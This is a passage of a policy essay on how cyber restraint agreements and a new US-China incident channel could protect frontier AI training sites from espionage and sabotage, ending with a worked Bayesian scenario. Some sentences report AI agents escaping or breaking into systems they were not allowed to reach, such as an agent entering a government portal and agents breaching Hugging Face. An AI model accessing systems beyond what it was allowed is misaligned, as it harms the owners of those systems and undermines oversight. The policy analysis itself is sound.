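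Live power readings from inside the site could reveal when a training run was nearing its end, which would help a saboteur choose the most damaging moment. Monthly totals released a few weeks late would be almost useless for timing sabotage but would still give a good idea of the site's size.

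## The record of cyber restraint agreements and its use for AI facilities

A ban on entering the systems that control a training run would be a promise to limit hacking. Governments have made such promises since 2013, and some broke theirs fairly quickly. In the most encouraging case, it is still unclear how much difference the promise made.

### The American-Russian hotline

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three channels for communicating about cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical warnings. Officials could send urgent questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged notices about missile launches. A telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

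The best-known use of the nuclear centers' link came on October 31, 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, when the Obama administration warned Moscow against further interference. The administration had already publicly blamed Russia for hacking Democratic Party emails. The message reportedly said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. American officials described the reply as noncommittal. Russian officials later offered to publish the whole exchange.

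It's hard to say what the warning achieved. American officials saw no attack on vote counting on election day, but Russia may never have planned one, and stolen emails kept appearing until the vote. The hotline equipment worked, but a hotline is most useful for clearing up mistakes, and in 2016 both governments had a fairly good idea of what Russia had done. A hotline would be more useful if a laboratory discovered a spy's foothold in its AI systems, because the victim might mistake it for something worse.

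### The 2015 pledge on commercial spying

In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks on cybercrime and to set up a hotline for disputes.

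Known Chinese intrusions fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten a month by the spring of 2016, according to the American security company FireEye. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it was reportedly preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganizing the army and cracking down on corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to moonlight for Chinese companies.

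Another possibility is that the hackers became better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its figures can't show whether there were fewer intrusions or defenders were finding a smaller share of them. (For the risk of misreading this makes no difference, since nobody misreads an intrusion that nobody finds. It makes a great deal of difference to the company that loses its secrets.)

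CrowdStrike, another security company, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to enter American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge, starting the day after it was announced. By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had said publicly that China had gone well beyond what it had agreed to. The United States had by then imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, so Beijing may have thought it had less to lose. I would guess that the threat of sanctions did more to restrain China than the promise did, though the two came together and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

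The wording would be almost useless for AI laboratories because it depends on why a government stole something, and a frontier model is both a commercial product and a possible military asset. A state that copied a model's weights could say it had done so for national security, and that might well be true.

### What the UN and the OSCE agreed

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One is that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law. The UN General Assembly endorsed the experts' report on December 23 of that year. That day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers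 with the attack.

The UN's members reaffirmed the norms in 2021. An expert group added that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so a government could designate its AI laboratories. The designation would protect them less than it seems to. The norm on critical infrastructure covers damage, so a foothold like Volt Typhoon's doesn't clearly violate it until someone uses it to cause damage. A training run, unlike a data center that processes customers' queries, provides no service to the public, so a lawyer could argue that ruining the run impairs nothing the norm protects.

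Another norm, which fits the problem better, asks a state that suffers an incident to consider all the relevant information before reacting, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. This is good advice, but a government that thinks it has ten days left may not follow it.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, adopted 16 voluntary measures in 2013 and 2016. Members name contact points, consult each other about incidents that could cause tension, and share information about how they protect critical infrastructure. Western governments say Russia still disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe just before its invasion in February 2022, though the measures were never meant to restrain a state that had decided on war. China isn't an OSCE member, so a similar arrangement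 for AI would need a different forum.

One candidate is the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN body that governments agreed to create in July 2025, when the previous working group finished. It is open to every UN member and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule, and a rule about AI training systems seems unlikely soon. The UN has also had a worldwide directory of contact points for cyber incidents since 2024, so a laboratory's government could at least find someone to contact.

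### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most here, have since made their own arrangement on AI. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, their leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

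China and the United States published separate texts about their agreement to discuss AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". Both texts mention a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident. China's text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

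Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. On October 8 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, asked when the AI dialogue would hold its first meeting, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On November 10 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met there on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

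In September, The Korea Times suggested that the promised exchange probably meant this summit. If so, the exchange took place. But *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes something more detailed. A person involved on the Chinese side had said that time was short in September, so the governments would leave specific problems until November. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a working session.

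There is even less evidence that the channel works, and no public record of a test or a call. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, published on November 17, 2026, reported that no one had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian's commentary lists similar gaps, including how quickly a government must report and what should happen if it doesn't. It's safest to treat the channel as something the governments have agreed to build.

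Even after two governments set up a communication channel, it works only if both are willing to use it. In February 2023, soon after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense ministers, and Beijing declined.

EconoTimes reported that Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving *its own* models. That would suit a company whose agent had escaped, but it doesn't obviously cover a laboratory that has found human hackers in its network and wants to know who sent them.

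### Naming protected sites

India and Pakistan have a simpler agreement that has lasted much longer. In the 1980s, a few years after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, Pakistan feared an Indian air strike on its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1988 the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else to do so. The agreement came into force in 1991. Every January 1 since 1992, each has given the other a list of its facilities with their latitude and longitude. The exchanges have continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025.

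The agreement has no inspectors, and each country's first list reportedly left out an enrichment plant. But governments have some reason to list every site, because leaving one out weakens their claim that it is protected. A similar agreement could cover AI. Washington and Beijing could exchange lists of the data centers where their companies train frontier models, perhaps a few dozen sites in all, and promise not to bomb or sabotage them. The lists should include the substations and cooling systems that keep the sites running. Otherwise, an attacker could cut off a data center's power without violating the agreement.

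Such a promise would mainly prevent physical attacks and crude cyberattacks, which a victim would notice immediately, but would do little about spying. The India-Pakistan agreement forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a facility, which presumably covers destructive hacking but not reading files. The agreement also binds only India and Pakistan. When India found malware on an administrative computer at its Kudankulam nuclear plant in 2019, researchers linked it to North Korea.

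Military planners would object that a data center running targeting software is a legitimate target in a war, and a government could indeed shelter its military computers by listing the sites that house them. Supporters of MAIM would object more strongly, because the promise would forbid what they want states to threaten. A hidden project might also look worse than before, since a rival that discovered an unlisted site would wonder why it was missing.

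It is unknown whether the Indian-Pakistani agreement has prevented any attack. Even without it, both countries have strong reasons not to bomb each other's reactors, since both have nuclear weapons and the fallout could drift across the border. An attack on an AI data center would produce no fallout, so restraint would depend more on the agreement itself.

### Banning sabotage or tampering

A broader ban could forbid all sabotage of AI projects without restricting spying. Unlike the 2015 pledge, it would depend on what an intruder did rather than why. Mazarr's mutual promise would be a ban of this kind, but a victim that found an intruder's foothold in its network would still have to decide whether to trust the promise.

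Enforcement depends on how easily the victim can tell that sabotage has happened and who did it. Let $r$ be the chance of doing both, $P$ the penalty for being caught and $G$ what the saboteur gains. Fear of the penalty is enough to keep the promise when

$$r \times P > G.$$

For crude sabotage, such as wiping a cluster, $r$ might be 0.9, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter it. For quiet damage that looks like a batch of faulty chips, $r$ might be 0.2, and the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain. These values are invented, but they suggest that a ban would discourage sabotage much less when the laboratory can't notice and undo the damage.

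A narrower rule would forbid changing anything in the systems that train a model, including its data, code and checkpoints, whether or not the change did harm. Engineers could check for changes by comparing files with protected copies. Installing a back door would be a breach, so a government couldn't excuse it as harmless preparation for spying. But a spy who used a stolen password and only read the logs would be within the rules, and could change a file the next day. Banning all entry, as in the clause in the previous section, would remove that ambiguity. Intelligence agencies would resist both rules, but they would resist the ban on entry more.

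Neither ban seems close. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses industry analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the new dialogue could define red lines on matters such as model theft and AI-enabled hacking, but describes this as more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. The two leaders' positions also make the bans look distant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

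### Reporting accidents and investigating together

Notice of accidents is much easier to ask for, and the September agreement already provides something close to it. Each government would tell the other when an AI agent from one of its companies had escaped or broken into something by mistake. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later.

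A prompt notice could keep the victim from blaming a foreign intelligence service, but it is hard to decide when the deadline should start running. If a company had to report within 24 hours of realizing what its agent had done, OpenAI could have met the deadline in July and still told Hugging Face nine days after the agents got in. If the deadline ran from the escape itself, a company that hadn't noticed the escape could break the rule without knowing it. Under either rule, prompt notice depends on how well companies monitor their own agents.

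A breach might become known when the victim traced the agent, as Hugging Face might have done. Companies would object to admitting accidents to a foreign government. A notice without logs would also be worth little, because a real spy could claim that a breach was an accident.

Logs would also be the basis of any joint investigation. The victim would share what it saw, the suspected government would share what it knew about the accounts or servers involved, and the two might correct a mistaken attribution before either acted on it. This would probably work best when the intruder is a criminal or an escaped agent, because both governments then want the truth to come out. A guilty government can use the investigation to learn how the victim detects intruders, or to offer a scapegoat. In late 2015 China told the United States that it had arrested the hackers who stole millions of personnel files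 from the US Office of Personnel Management, and that they were criminals. American officials suspected the Chinese state and had no good way to check China's claim.

Everyone would know if a government refused to cooperate, but they might not know if it cooperated dishonestly. Laboratories would object to sharing their logs, because the logs that show an intruder's path also show how the training cluster is arranged. A neutral technical team could examine the logs and report only its conclusions, but both governments would have to agree on the team before they needed it.

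### What a government could do alone

Buchanan doubted that treaties would solve the problem, and several of his remedies need no agreement. The first is better basic security, and the others are meant to show restraint by giving something up.

His main example is disclosing software flaws so that their makers can fix them. American and Chinese laboratories both use PyTorch, an open-source package for training models. If the NSA found a serious flaw in it, the agency could keep the flaw as a way into Chinese clusters, or report it and protect everybody. Reporting it would close one route to sabotage and give up something valuable, so a Chinese official might take notice. But the official could see only the flaws that the agency reported, and would reasonably suspect it of keeping the best ones. Reporting a flaw also becomes a smaller sacrifice as AI systems find more of them, because the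 agency can replace it more easily, though its own hackers would still object.

Buchanan also recommends that a government say in advance how it will respond to intrusions. It could announce that it will protest and expel any intruder found in a laboratory's email, but treat any change to a training run as an attack. This wouldn't prevent the first misreading, but it might prevent an excessive response. Critics would correctly say that it tells spies how much they can get away with, though most spies probably have a fair idea already.

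### A foothold is found and someone makes a call

Suppose an American laboratory finds that an intruder has gained access to the software managing its largest training run, ten days before the run is due to finish. The tools resemble those of a Chinese group, and the intruder does not seem to have changed anything. Assume, optimistically, that the new channel exists and covers this kind of incident, and that the White House decides to use it.

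| Message | Why the other side might believe it | What the sender has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: we found an intruder in a system that controls training | Inventing this would gain it little | That it has found the foothold, and roughly where |
| Washington: the intruder is yours | Only if evidence comes with it | Logs, and perhaps secret sources |
| Washington: if nothing has changed, we will expel it and stop there | It responded to Volt Typhoon in much the same way | How much spying it will put up with |
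| Beijing: it isn't ours | Little reason, since a guilty state would say so too | Nothing, unless it helps to find the culprit |
| Beijing: it is ours, but it only collects information | The admission is embarrassing, but a saboteur could make it too | That it spies on American laboratories |
| Beijing: these are our other footholds, and we are leaving them | It gives up something valuable | Its methods and targets |
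| Beijing: a company's AI agent did this by accident | The agent's logs match the laboratory's | The logs, and perhaps an unreleased model |

In the earlier example, an intruder who could change checkpoints had a 25% chance of being a saboteur, and the government acted above 8%. If spies and saboteurs are equally likely to deny everything, a denial leaves the chance at 25%. Now suppose that 30% of spies, but only 5% of saboteurs, would hand over their other footholds. If Beijing does so, the chance of sabotage becomes

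$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.05}{0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.30} \approx 0.05,$$

and Washington can stand down. If Beijing doesn't, the chance rises to about 31%, so an unhelpful answer leaves Washington somewhat more alarmed than it was before the call.

The assumption that 30% of spies would disclose their footholds is surely too high, because intelligence agencies hate giving up access. If hardly any would, a refusal is almost no evidence of sabotage, and the estimated chance of sabotage stays near 25%. A saboteur might also disclose five footholds and keep a sixth. If 15% of saboteurs would try this, the chance of sabotage after a disclosure would be about 14% instead of 5%, which is still above the threshold.

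So the channel is unlikely to establish what the intruder wanted, but it could still be useful for messages about what each side will do next, which the other can check within days. Washington can say that it is expelling the intruder and pausing the run, and Beijing can watch for anything worse. If Beijing says that its people will stay out of that cluster, the laboratory can monitor for further intrusions.

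The timing of Washington's call matters more than its wording, because a saboteur who learns that the laboratory has found the foothold has a reason to use it immediately, before losing it. Before the call, the laboratory should therefore save a clean checkpoint where the intruder can't reach it and cut off the intruder's access.
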